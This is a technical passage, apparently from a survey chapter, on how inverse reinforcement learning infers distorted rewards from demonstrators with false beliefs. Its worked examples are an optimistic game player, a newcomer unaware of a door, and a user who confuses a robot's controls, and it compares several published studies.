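People can also take a dangerous path because they think it is safe. A player in a video game has reached a waypoint and can stop there for 1 point, or carry on past a pool of lava to a goal worth 3. Falling into the lava ends the game with 0 points. The player thinks the crossing succeeds nine times in ten, but the ground is slippery and the true chance is only 0.4. (There is again no discounting.)

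The player values the crossing at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and stopping at 1. The log-odds of crossing are therefore 1.7, so a noisily rational player crosses 85% of the time. A player who knew the true chance would value the crossing at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and cross 55% of the time. Crossing is slightly better than stopping even at the true chance, so the false belief only exaggerates a real advantage.

### An inflated goal or a love of risk

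The learner is given the true chance of reaching the goal and assumes that the player knows it too. At that chance, crossing has an advantage of only 0.2 points, which is too small to explain how often the player crosses. If the value of the goal, G, is the only free number, the learner solves 0.4 × G − 1 = 1.7 and gets 6.75, more than twice the true value. For a true chance p, the inferred value is 2.7/p, so it rises as the chance falls. At p = 0.01, it is 270.

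A learner that is given the value of the goal, and fits the value of failure instead, estimates that value at 2.5. The player then appears to like the lava, and to prefer it to stopping safely. The estimate never rises above 2.7, however small the true chance of crossing safely, because a moderate liking for lava is enough to explain the behaviour when almost every crossing ends in it.

If the learner can fit a free weight on the crossing itself, it infers a bonus of 1.5. This bonus is the belief-error term (0.5 × 3), but it looks like a taste for thrills. A learner can reach a similar conclusion using the method economists use to measure attitudes to risk. It takes the points as given, assumes that x points give the player a satisfaction of x^k, and finds that k = 1.74 fits. An exponent above 1 makes long shots attractive and usually indicates risk seeking, but the player is risk-neutral.

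Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, reach the same result from a theory of optimism. In their model, people choose what to believe and can raise the probability of any outcome up to a fixed multiple of its original value. The most pleasant belief moves probability to the best outcomes and leaves none for the worst. People who choose it judge each option by the average of its best outcomes, and Burgh and Melo show that they behave as risk seekers. A multiple of 2.25 would produce the player's belief.

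Optimism can also hide a real dislike of risk. Burgh and Melo note that both optimism and dislike of risk influence the decision to start a business. If the player were very cautious, with an exponent of 0.26, the false belief would bring the crossing rate to 55%. An informed player who is neutral about risk crosses at the same rate, so the learner's data would show nothing unusual.

### Taking the inferred reward to worse odds

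Suppose a robot uses these rewards on a new level where the crossing succeeds only 20% of the time. The robot uses the correct probability and picks the option with the higher expected value. With the inflated goal reward, the crossing is worth 0.2 × 6.75 = 1.35, so the robot crosses. An informed player would value it at 0.6 and stop. The robot therefore scores an average of 0.4 points less per game than it would by stopping.

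| Reward the robot uses | Chance of success above which it crosses | Choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 33% | Stops |
| Goal worth 6.75 | 15% | Crosses |
| Points raised to the power 1.74 | 15% | Crosses |
| Lava worth 2.5 | Any | Crosses |
| Bonus of 1.5 for crossing | Any | Crosses |

The robot that likes lava is easy to detect, because it will walk into a pool even when there is no goal behind it. The inflated goal reward is harder to detect, because every robot in the table crosses on the original level, including the one with the true reward, so a test there would not distinguish them.

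An inflated goal can also do more harm than a needless aversion. A robot that avoids safe ledges usually wastes time, but one that overrates a goal takes too much risk to reach it. If a fall on the new level loses 10 points and the robot accounts for this, the true reward justifies crossing only when the chance of success is above 85%. With the inflated goal, the robot crosses whenever the chance is above 66%.

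### Simulated demonstrators who underestimate slips

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) simulated a longer version of this choice in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their maps were 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and one waypoint worth 1. Lava was worth 0, and a demonstrator who entered it was stuck there. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The discount factor was 0.98, high enough that a well-informed demonstrator would still prefer the goal to the nearer waypoint.

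The demonstrators were noisily rational but underestimated how often unintended moves occurred. The more they underestimated this, the more they favoured the goal over the waypoint, even when the waypoint was much closer and safer to reach. The learner knew the true dynamics and had to infer only the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the demonstrators would visit each square, so chance variation in the data did not affect the results.

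The error in the inferred value rose with the error in the belief. It also rose with the gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour the learner would predict from the true reward, though less than proportionally, in line with an upper bound proved in the paper. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the squares the demonstrator visited.

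The three maps differed only in the position of the waypoint. As the belief got worse, the reward error and the gap in behaviour both rose fastest on map A. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the gap in behaviour a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief. This makes sense because the waypoint's position affects how many choices depend on the risk of slipping.

A learner can probably overestimate a goal by more than this experiment shows. The learner here could choose only among 64 values between 1 and 4, so it could overestimate the goal by at most 1 point. If the best answer had been 6.75, it would have had to choose 4. If the estimates were too high, as in the player's case, this limit may also partly explain why the error grew slowly.

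Shah and colleagues, who found general overcaution harmless in their simulations, also tested an "overconfident" demonstrator. It planned as if the most likely result of each move were even more likely, and so took short routes past penalties. When the demonstrator made no random errors and the learner planned exactly, overconfidence barely mattered. The robot collected 97.5% of the maximum reward, against 98.1% after learning from a demonstrator with correct beliefs. With noisily rational demonstrators, and a learner that used a neural network to imitate such planning, the figures were 84.1% and 90.7%. Underconfidence had not reduced the reward in that comparison, so overconfidence may do more damage than underconfidence even when the destination matters most.

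### Two formulas for false confidence

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write biases as changes to the Bellman equation. Two of their formulas change the transition probabilities. The first represents the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over random events:

P_n(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a)^n / Σ P(s''|s,a)^n

The sum runs over all possible next states. At n = 1, the belief is correct. As n grows, the person becomes certain of the most likely result, and as n approaches 0, every possible result seems equally likely. If a move works 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 thinks it works 97% of the time, while a person with n = 0.1 thinks it works 38% of the time.

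The formula makes people overconfident only when the result they want is also the likeliest. The player's crossing fails more often than it succeeds, so n = 3 would lower the believed chance of success from 40% to 23%. To get the player's belief we need the formula for optimism and pessimism:

P_ω(s'|s,a) ∝ P(s'|s,a) × exp( ω ( r(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ) )

Here the believed probability of a result depends on how good the result is. A positive value of the parameter ω describes an optimist, a negative value a pessimist, and zero a person with correct beliefs. With ω = 0.87, the player believes that a true chance of 0.4 is 0.9.

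*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) had earlier proposed an economic model with a similar structure, in which the payoff from an event affects beliefs as if it were evidence that the event will happen. A single parameter sets the direction and weight of this evidence. The player's desire for the goal has the same effect as evidence that multiplies the odds the player gives to a successful crossing by 13.5.

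This kind of optimist has no fixed beliefs about the dynamics, because the beliefs change with the goal's value. If the goal were worth 6, the player would believe the chance of reaching it was 99%, and if it were worth 1, 61%. A learner that fits the goal's value would infer 14.9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. It would therefore exaggerate large values by a larger factor than small ones, and a correction worked out for one value would be wrong for another.

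Whether the error fades with experience also depends on its source. Unlike the walker, who avoided the ledge, the player keeps testing the belief. If the player is as sure of the 90% as someone who has seen nine successes in ten crossings, and adds each new result to that tally, the error halves, on average, after ten more crossings. But the optimism formula distorts the true probabilities, so an optimist who has seen thousands of crossings and could state the odds correctly would still plan as if the chance of success were 90%.

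### When inference does worse than the prior

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people, because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Besides the two false beliefs about dynamics, they simulated random noise, three forms of short-sightedness, a distorted sense of gains and losses, and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

The experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action led to one of two possible next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used exact Bayesian inference. It started with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplied it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that function, and rescaled the results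 to sum to one. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the learner's final probability for the true reward function. Lower is better, and a learner that is confident in a wrong answer gets a very high log loss.

The learner did far worse when it treated a biased person as noisily rational than when it used the correct model, and sometimes it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. Chan and colleagues also found serious harm in a driving simulation.

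The lava game shows how evidence can make a learner worse off. Suppose the goal is worth either 3 or 6.75, and the learner initially assigns each value a 50% probability. It then receives data on 30 choices, in which the player crosses as often as expected.

| Chance of success the player believes in | Chance the learner assumes the player believes in | Odds after 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 (the truth) | 390 to 1 for the wrong value |
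| 0.9 | 0.7 | 71 to 1 for the right value |
| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.4 | 1,550 to 1 for the right value |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 49,000 to 1 for the right value |

In the first row, the learner starts with even odds and ends up almost certain of the wrong answer, and more data would only make it more certain.

The learner in the second row knows the player is overconfident but underestimates by how much, and it still reaches the right answer. In many of their simulations, Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually beat one that assumed noisy rationality. The learner still did better than with noisy rationality when it had the type slightly wrong, such as when the person planned only a few steps ahead and the learner assumed a steep discount on later rewards, or the other way round.

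This result and Shah and colleagues' finding that overconfidence barely reduced a robot's reward seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. Shah and colleagues counted the reward a robot collected in the same grid, where finding the best square is nearly enough. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which scores the probability given to the true reward. It penalizes every confident mistake about values, including mistakes that would not change a route in that grid. Log loss is the more relevant warning if the learned reward will be used elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how much reward a robot would lose there.

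### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

In the last row of the table, a learner that correctly models the player's false belief gets stronger evidence about what the goal is worth from the overconfident player than from one who knows the truth. The overconfident player counts each extra point at the goal as 0.9 points and the informed player counts it as 0.4, so the overconfident player's choices respond more to the goal's value.

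Chan and colleagues found this effect across their random problems. With enough data, a learner that knew the person's bias exactly did better than it did with a perfectly rational person for at least one setting of every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses. With 30 steps of behaviour, the learner did best with optimism at ω = 3.16 and next best with n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula. At n = 0.1, however, the person believes the world is more random than it is, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.

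These results use the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse. The rational person in the comparison is also a weak baseline, because they never make a random error. Chan and colleagues prove that such a person's choices can reveal nothing about what they value. For example, if one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0, a perfectly rational person always picks the first, whichever value it has. A noisily rational person picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so enough choices reveal its value. Noise alone therefore accounts for some of the advantage over the rational person, but optimism at its best setting also beat noise at its best setting.

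A 5-by-5 grid based on a frozen lake gave similar results and makes the reason easier to see. Holes were worth −10, two reward squares were worth between 0 and 4 each, and moves went sideways 20% of the time. In one position next to a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist with ω = 3.16 ignores the hole and moves up or down toward the larger reward, so the move reveals which one that is. This optimism is extreme enough that, in the lava game, a person would believe a 40% chance of success was 99.99%.

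The driving simulation tested short-sightedness, not false beliefs about dynamics. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the weight, and the log loss stayed at 1.38, about the same as for a random guess among the four. Drivers who planned 3 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69, the score for narrowing four possibilities down to two.

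Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they acknowledge that the robot needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, while a rough model is enough to avoid the worst errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that a method must either assume such a model or learn it from data.

### Treating optimism as noise

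A simpler idea is to keep the standard model and adjust its noise level until it fits the person. Assuming too much noise does limited harm by itself. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if a person is less noisy than the learner assumes, the learner just infers a reward that is larger than the true one by a constant factor.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the opposite mistake, assuming too little noise, can be serious because the learner becomes overconfident and may take people's errors for preferences. They also tried adjusting the noise level for simulated people with biases, including optimism as Chan and colleagues defined it. They first observed each person pursuing a known reward, chose the noise level that fitted best, and then used it to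 infer unknown rewards. This helped with short-sighted people. With optimists and pessimists it made no difference, and the learner's losses grew as the bias got stronger.

If the learner is given the goal's true value of 3, it infers that the player is 8.5 times as sensitive to differences in value as the standard model assumes, because the player responds so strongly to an advantage of 0.2 points. With that setting, it infers a value of 3.8 for a goal worth 6 and 2.5 for a goal worth 1, so it gives similar values to very different goals. If the goal is worth 2, no noise level can explain the player's choices. The player would still cross 69% of the time, although stopping is better on the true odds, and noise can't make anyone choose the worse option more often than the better one. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that the best noise level for an optimist varied a lot from one reward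 to another, and that for some strong biases no reward fitted well.

They suggest that asking people to compare finished games would avoid the problem. Someone who compares a game that reached the goal with one that stopped at the waypoint is comparing 3 points with 1, and doesn't need to know how likely either result was. They have not shown that this works, since the simulated comparisons in their study tested short-sightedness. The games must be finished for the argument to hold. When the participants who steered Elfie compared plans that nobody had carried out, their beliefs about the ground affected their answers.

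## A shortcut the demonstrator does not know about

People also take long routes because they don't know about a short one. Suppose a newcomer to an office building has to get to a meeting. Arriving is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The short way takes 3 steps and goes through an unmarked door that looks like part of the wall. The long way takes 9 steps and passes a café. The short way is therefore worth 7 and the long way 1. (There is no discounting here either.)

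A newcomer who doesn't know about the door has a false belief about dynamics and plans as if the door were a wall. Pushing at that spot leads into the meeting room, but the newcomer expects it to lead nowhere, and expects to waste effort worth 3.9 on walking up to the wall and back. The newcomer therefore values the short way at 1 − 3.9 = −2.9. The log-odds of taking the long way are 3.9, so a noisily rational newcomer takes it 98% of the time. Someone who knew about the door would take the long way about once in 400 trips.

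### How a café becomes a goal

The learner has a correct floor plan and assumes that the newcomer has the same one. If its only free weight, w, is for passing the café, it solves (1 + w) − 7 = 3.9 and gets w = 9.9. The newcomer then appears to care almost as much about passing the café as about getting to the meeting. If the free weight is for the door instead, the learner infers an equally strong dislike of the door. If both weights are free, the data determine only the difference between them, and a learner that favours small weights splits it evenly, with 4.95 for the café and −4.95 for the door.

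The belief-error term is 9.9, as it was for the walker, but for a different reason. The walker was wrong by only 0.1 about the chance of a fall, and the term was large because a fall was so bad. The newcomer assigns zero probability to something that is certain to happen, so an ordinary difference in value is enough to make the term this large.

In a new building, a robot that uses the café reward will walk up to 9 extra steps to pass a café, and a robot that uses the door penalty will walk up to 9 extra steps to avoid an unmarked door. If the learner's feature refers only to the door in the original building, the penalty does no harm elsewhere.

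Anything else on the long route, such as a window or a noticeboard, could have taken the café's place. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. A similar mistake could occur with the grid maps in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), where participants watch an expert and a novice. The novice doesn't know which wizard has an amulet and checks several. A learner that assumed the novice knew would have to conclude that the novice wanted to make the extra visits.

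Other trips can show that the café is not a goal. Suppose the newcomer also walks from the lift to a printer, and passing the café would add 4 steps. The newcomer takes this detour on 2% of trips, but the inferred reward predicts 99.7%. A few trips to the printer are enough to rule out the café, and the learner then has to assign the whole 9.9 to the door. Trips elsewhere don't involve the door, so they can't correct that error.

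A learner that observes each step can also use the fact that the newcomer leaves the café. If every step spent there were worth 9.9, the newcomer would stay and never get to the meeting, so the café explanation works only if the reward counts once per trip.

### When nobody tries the door

So far, the newcomer has occasionally tried the wall. Someone who doesn't notice there is anything to try never will, so the data put no upper limit on their inferred dislike of the door.

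The standard choice formula, as Rawat and Rust present it, gives every feasible action a positive probability. If the learner treats the door as feasible and the penalty for using it is d, the formula gives the long way a probability of 1/(1 + e^(6 − d)). That is 50% at d = 6, 98% at d = 9.9 and 99.995% at d = 16. Every increase in d makes a record in which the demonstrator never uses the door more likely, so the best-fitting penalty is infinite.

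In practice, the learner returns a finite number because it has a prior or uses regularization, which penalizes large weights. Suppose its prior for d is a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows its best estimate of d after different numbers of trips, none of them through the door.

| Trips observed | Prior with standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
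| 10 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 19.2 |

The estimate keeps growing slowly with more data, but it never measures anything about the newcomer. Other priors can have a much larger effect. If the learner considers all penalties from 0 to 20 equally likely and reports its posterior mean, it infers a penalty of 15.5 after 100 trips, or 56 if the range is 0 to 100.

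The walker who exaggerated the danger of the ledge still weighed it against the detour and rejected it by a definite margin, so with a long enough record the inferred penalty would settle at 10.6. A demonstrator who is unaware of an option never weighs it, so there is no margin to measure. Even when a margin exists, a record may be too short to measure it. For example, a newcomer who tries the wall on 2% of trips has an 82% chance of not trying it in the first ten trips.

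An infinite penalty is the same as a prohibition, so Scobee and Sastry's method, which would have put the ledge off limits, would forbid the door too. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that if a learner wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it.

### What happens after the newcomer finds the door

The walker needed 17 safe crossings to get over the fear of the ledge, but one push is enough to reveal a door. The newcomer has a 2% chance of pushing it on each trip, so the first push comes after 50 trips on average. After that, the newcomer uses the door almost every time. If the learner pools 50 trips from before the discovery with 50 from after it, it infers that the café is worth about 6. That value exactly offsets the extra steps, so the learner predicts an even split between the two routes, which is wrong for both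 periods.

A sudden and lasting switch from one route to the other is evidence that the newcomer has learned something, since a fixed reward can't explain it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. They consider two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner's average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The other kind gradually settles into noisily rational behaviour that is right for the real environment. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for particular inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

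A newcomer could fit either description if they find the door, but not if they never notice it, because they then keep losing 6 points on every trip. A robot could help by using the door while the newcomer watches, but a robot with the café reward or the door penalty also takes the long way, just as the walker's robot avoided the ledge.

### Restaurants that people don't know about

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for this kind of ignorance. Their map is a grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. In one scene, a person sets off towards the Vegetarian Cafe but turns aside and eats at the second donut branch, although the first was closer to where they started. In another, the person takes a roundabout route to the Vegetarian Cafe, past the Noodle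 Shop, which is closed.

The simulated people are noisily rational, and they update their beliefs about which places are open when they see a place. They may also discount later rewards in a way that makes them give in to temptation and abandon their own plans. The learner starts with a range of possibilities for how much a person values each restaurant, what they believe and how prone they are to temptation, then works out which combinations make the observed path likely.

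The conclusions about beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, the roundabout route is most plausible when they also like noodles a lot. If they didn't believe it was open, the route is equally plausible whether they like noodles or not.

Evans and colleagues did not test a learner whose model of the person left out only false beliefs, but their setup implies what it would infer. Leaving temptation aside, a learner that assumes the person knew about the nearer donut branch has to conclude that they prefer the farther one or chose at random. It would send them to the farther branch in future. In the noodle scene, a learner that assumes the person knew the shop was closed learns nothing about whether they like noodles, even if they crossed town for them, because a closed shop can't affect an informed person's plan.

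To see whether such inferences match common sense, the researchers asked 31 people to explain the donut path and 40 to explain the roundabout one in their own words. Many gave the explanation that applies to the unmarked door, such as "He did not know there was a closer location." The researchers sorted the answers into four types and compared them with how well the model could explain the path under each type. For each path, the top three explanations were the same for people and the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

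This is modest support. Agreeing on the top three of four explanations is the same as agreeing on the least likely one, which would happen by chance one time in four for each path. In a further test, 54% of 50 people agreed with the model's preferred answer, but that test concerned temptation, not false beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites this work as showing that people have little trouble inferring and accounting for each other's suboptimality, which is a stronger claim than these results justify. The figures on the map had no real preferences, so the study could not test whether the judges were right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

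### A food truck that isn't there

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) provides stronger evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes visit, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from the student. In the most informative scene, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

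Although the Mexican truck is nowhere in the scene, observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and wrongly expected to find that truck behind the building. A learner that assumes the student knew where every truck was can't infer this preference. Under that assumption, an absent truck plays no part in the student's plans, so the learner's estimate of how much the student likes Mexican food stays at its prior. The learner also has to treat the walk around the building as noise.

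*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared both kinds of learner with the average ratings of 16 people across 73 scenes. The learner that inferred beliefs and desires together correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. The learner that assumed correct beliefs correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. The 2011 figures were similar, but the two studies have nearly identical designs and the same number of participants, so they may not be independent.

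The 0.72 shows that a learner can ignore beliefs and still get some preferences right. Students usually end up at a truck they like, and any learner can see which one. The strength of a student's desire for the missing truck is harder to infer. The student never gets to eat there, so beyond a certain point a stronger desire explains the walk no better than a weaker one. As with the unmarked door, the upper limit came from the prior, which in the 2011 model capped a truck's value at 100.

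Researchers have since extended this approach. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs and goals to model in a given situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies language models that navigate grids. The researchers decoded a model's map of the grid from its internal activations and judged its moves against both that map and the real one. A move that looks aimless on the real map may be sensible on the model's map if that map contains an error. A learner observing a human newcomer has no activations to decode, so it has to infer the newcomer's map from behaviour.

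### When the learner's map is the wrong one

The learner may also be wrong about the door. If everyone avoids it, perhaps it is locked and they all know it. People readily infer facts about the world from how others act. In a second experiment in the 2017 study, participants couldn't see where three food carts were and had to work it out from how someone searched for them. Their answers correlated at 0.91 with those of the model that reasoned about beliefs.

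In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) address cases where the demonstrator knew something the records omit. For example, a doctor's good decision can look like a mistake if nobody recorded what the doctor saw. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the demonstrator's actions look optimal.

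For the newcomer, that change might be a notice saying that the door is locked. The notice never existed, but adding it would lead the learner to the right reward, because the newcomer plans the same way whether the door is locked or they don't know about it. But the robot should not plan as if the door were locked, or it will take the long way to the meeting despite having the correct reward.

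## Controls that do not do what the demonstrator thinks

People who misunderstand a machine's controls can be wrong about every move they make with it. For example, a demonstrator might use a left button and a right button to steer a robot along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The demonstrator wants the robot in cell 5, where it earns 1 point per step, but thinks the left button moves it right and the right button moves it left. With the robot in cell 3, they press left and expect it to go right. When it goes left, they blame bad luck and keep pressing left until the robot is pushing against the wall in cell 1.

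The learner uses the buttons' true effects and assumes that the demonstrator knows them, so it infers that the goal is in cell 1. If the demonstrator makes no random errors, they press left in every cell, as a well-informed person who wanted cell 1 would, so more data can't distinguish the two.

### Values turned upside down

Random errors don't reveal the mistake either. The table describes a noisily rational demonstrator with a discount of 0.9, whose values are calculated on the assumption that every later press will be the best one.

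| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the demonstrator | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Chance of pressing left | 66% | 80% | 82% | 85% | 71% |
| Inferred reward | 1.24 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0 |

In cell 3, the demonstrator expects the left button to lead to cell 4 and the right button to lead to cell 2. The log-odds of pressing left are therefore 0.9 × (9 − 7.29) = 1.54. The learner knows that left really leads to cell 2, so it has to conclude that cell 2 is worth 1.71 more than cell 4, when the demonstrator values it at 1.71 less. The same thing happens in every cell, and the learner gets a perfect fit by turning all the demonstrator's values upside down. The last row shows the reward on cells that produces these upside-down values. (Adding the same amount to every cell changes nothing, so the lowest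 is set at 0.)

A learner whose reward function can also depend on button presses may instead infer that the demonstrator prefers pressing the left button. The belief-error term in cell 3 is +1.54 for pressing left and −1.54 for pressing right.

The demonstrator wants the robot in cell 5, but it spends 64% of its time in cell 1 and only 0.3% in cell 5. A robot that plans with the reward inferred for each cell also heads for cell 1, and better planning only gets it there sooner. The walker's robot took needless detours but still reached the hut, whereas this one goes as far as it can from cell 5.

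Inverting the values looks like moving the goal to the other end of the corridor if the goal is at one end, but it looks like an aversion if the goal is in the middle. A demonstrator who wants the robot in cell 3 but thinks each button does the opposite of what it does will drive the robot away from that cell on both sides, and the learner will infer that the demonstrator dislikes the middle of the corridor.

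### Mirror images on a grid

A demonstrator might steer a robot around a grid with four direction buttons and confuse only up and down. If they want the robot to reach the top-right corner, it moves right as intended but down when they mean up, and it ends in the bottom-right corner. The inferred goal is then the bottom-right corner, which is the true goal flipped vertically.

The demonstrator's button presses almost perfectly match those of an informed person who wants the bottom-right corner. If the demonstrator values each square at minus its distance from the goal, and chooses buttons by the square they expect to land on, the two press each button exactly as often everywhere except in the top and bottom rows. In the bottom-right corner, the demonstrator is still trying to go up, so they press down 53% of the time and right 20%. The informed person would press each of them 37% of the time,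 because either button pushes the robot into a wall and leaves it in place. A learner that can assign rewards only to squares has to treat this difference as noise.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, simulated this error and another they call "rotated belief". In the second, a person presses left to go up, presses up to go left, and swaps right and down in the same way. Someone aiming for the top-right corner ends up in the bottom-left.

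Despite its name, this error is a reflection across the diagonal from top-left to bottom-right, so the two corners on that diagonal stay in place. A demonstrator who wants the top-left corner needs to go both up and left, so confusing the two hardly matters away from the walls.

A real quarter turn, which rotates every intended move by 90 degrees, would instead make the robot circle a goal in the middle of the grid. No reward on squares explains this, because each corner of the loop would have to be better than the one before, all the way round.

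### When the mix-up varies from place to place

The same contradiction arises if the demonstrator is right about the controls in some places and wrong in others. This can happen with a remote-controlled car, whose left and right seem to swap when it drives towards its operator.

In the corridor example, suppose the demonstrator wants to reach cell 5 but is wrong about which button moves the robot which way in cells 2 and 4 only. Depending on where it starts, the robot moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 3 and 4, or stays in cell 5. To explain every press, the learner would have to rank cell 4 above cell 2, 2 above 1, 1 above 3, 3 above 5, and 5 above 4. This ranking is circular, so the learner has to treat some presses as random errors.

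A uniform reversal involves no such contradiction, since all the presses are consistent with cells further left being better. It is more dangerous for a learner that assumes correct beliefs, because the learner cannot tell from the fit that an assumption has failed.

A demonstrator who is wrong about the controls in the same way everywhere won't necessarily appear to pursue a coherent wrong goal, though. Four buttons can be matched with four directions in 24 ways, and opposite directions stay opposite in only 8 of them, including the correct one. In the other 16, someone who wants to go up and right may send the robot alternately left and right.

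### Gong and Zhang's simulation

Gong and Zhang used a 7 by 7 grid. One randomly chosen corner had a reward weight of 5 and another a penalty weight of −5, and each corner had more influence on the squares near it. The simulated person usually rated the robot's behaviour instead of steering it. The robot moved at random, and the person gave high ratings to actions they would have chosen themselves, given what they believed the actions did. A person who believed up and down were reversed and wanted the robot to go up would therefore give the "down" action a high rating.

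They compared four methods. Their own method, GeReL, and a variant of Herman and colleagues' SERD that they adapted to ratings both infer the person's beliefs together with the reward. The other two, a version of GeReL with fixed beliefs and maximum-entropy IRL, assume that the person believes the true dynamics. Maximum-entropy IRL learned from demonstrations that followed the person's own policy. In the table, the reward error is the distance between the inferred and true rewards. The behaviour error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour each method infers the person expects and the behaviour the person actually expects.

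| | Reward error, up and down reversed | Behaviour error | Reward error, "rotated" | Behaviour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.23 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.63 |
| GeReL, correct beliefs assumed | 26.72 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 1.43 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 23.32 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 1.55 |

The two versions of GeReL differ only in what they assume about the person's beliefs, and the version that assumes the person was right about the controls had roughly twice the reward error. Gong and Zhang report that both methods that make this assumption converged "in the completely opposite direction" from the true reward. The SERD variant moved in the right direction but stopped further from the true reward than GeReL did. They attribute this gap to the smoothing effect of the soft Bellman equations.

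A mirror image is the exact opposite of the true reward only if the penalty corner is directly across the mirror line from the reward corner. With up and down reversed, this is true of a third of random placements. In the rest, the mirror image moves the reward or the penalty to a corner that originally had neither.

The behaviour errors also show that the wrong rewards fitted badly here, whereas they fitted perfectly in the corridor. A careful user of maximum-entropy IRL might therefore have noticed that something was wrong here. The walls and the two extra buttons probably explain some of the poor fit, and the limited set of features the methods used to build the reward may also have contributed. The reward errors are harder to interpret, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour and the averages were published without any measure of how much the runs varied.

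Gong and Zhang also ran a study with human raters and a coffee-delivery robot, where the misunderstanding was about the robot's abilities.

### Scrambled buttons and the reward a robot earns

Reddy and colleagues measured how much such an error harms a robot's performance. Their grid also had 49 squares, any of which could be the target. Reaching the target earned a large bonus, getting closer to it earned a smaller reward, and leaving the grid brought a large penalty. The simulated demonstrators had four buttons that were randomly scrambled in the same way on every square, and they acted almost optimally for the controls they thought they had.

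The researchers inferred a reward from the demonstrations, trained a policy on it, and counted how much true reward the policy collected. They repeated this for ten random targets, with ten random seeds each.

- When the learner assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, it failed to learn the reward.
- When it used beliefs that the researchers' algorithm had already estimated from other tasks, it recovered an accurate reward, and the policy did well.
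- When a variant of SERD estimated beliefs and reward at once, the policy did better than a random one but much worse than with the separately estimated beliefs.

The second learner had a large advantage because its algorithm had seen the demonstrator pursue known targets. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing the targets helps than that one algorithm is better than another.

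Shah and colleagues' overcautious demonstrator did much less harm, probably because it still reached the good squares. A demonstrator with scrambled buttons may never reach the target.

In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the buttons differently in different squares. These beliefs were much harder for their algorithm to learn than a single scramble that applied everywhere. A uniform scramble is therefore easier to correct if the learner allows for it, though it can be harder to notice. They didn't test how well the learner inferred rewards when the scramble varied.

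### Wouldn't people notice?

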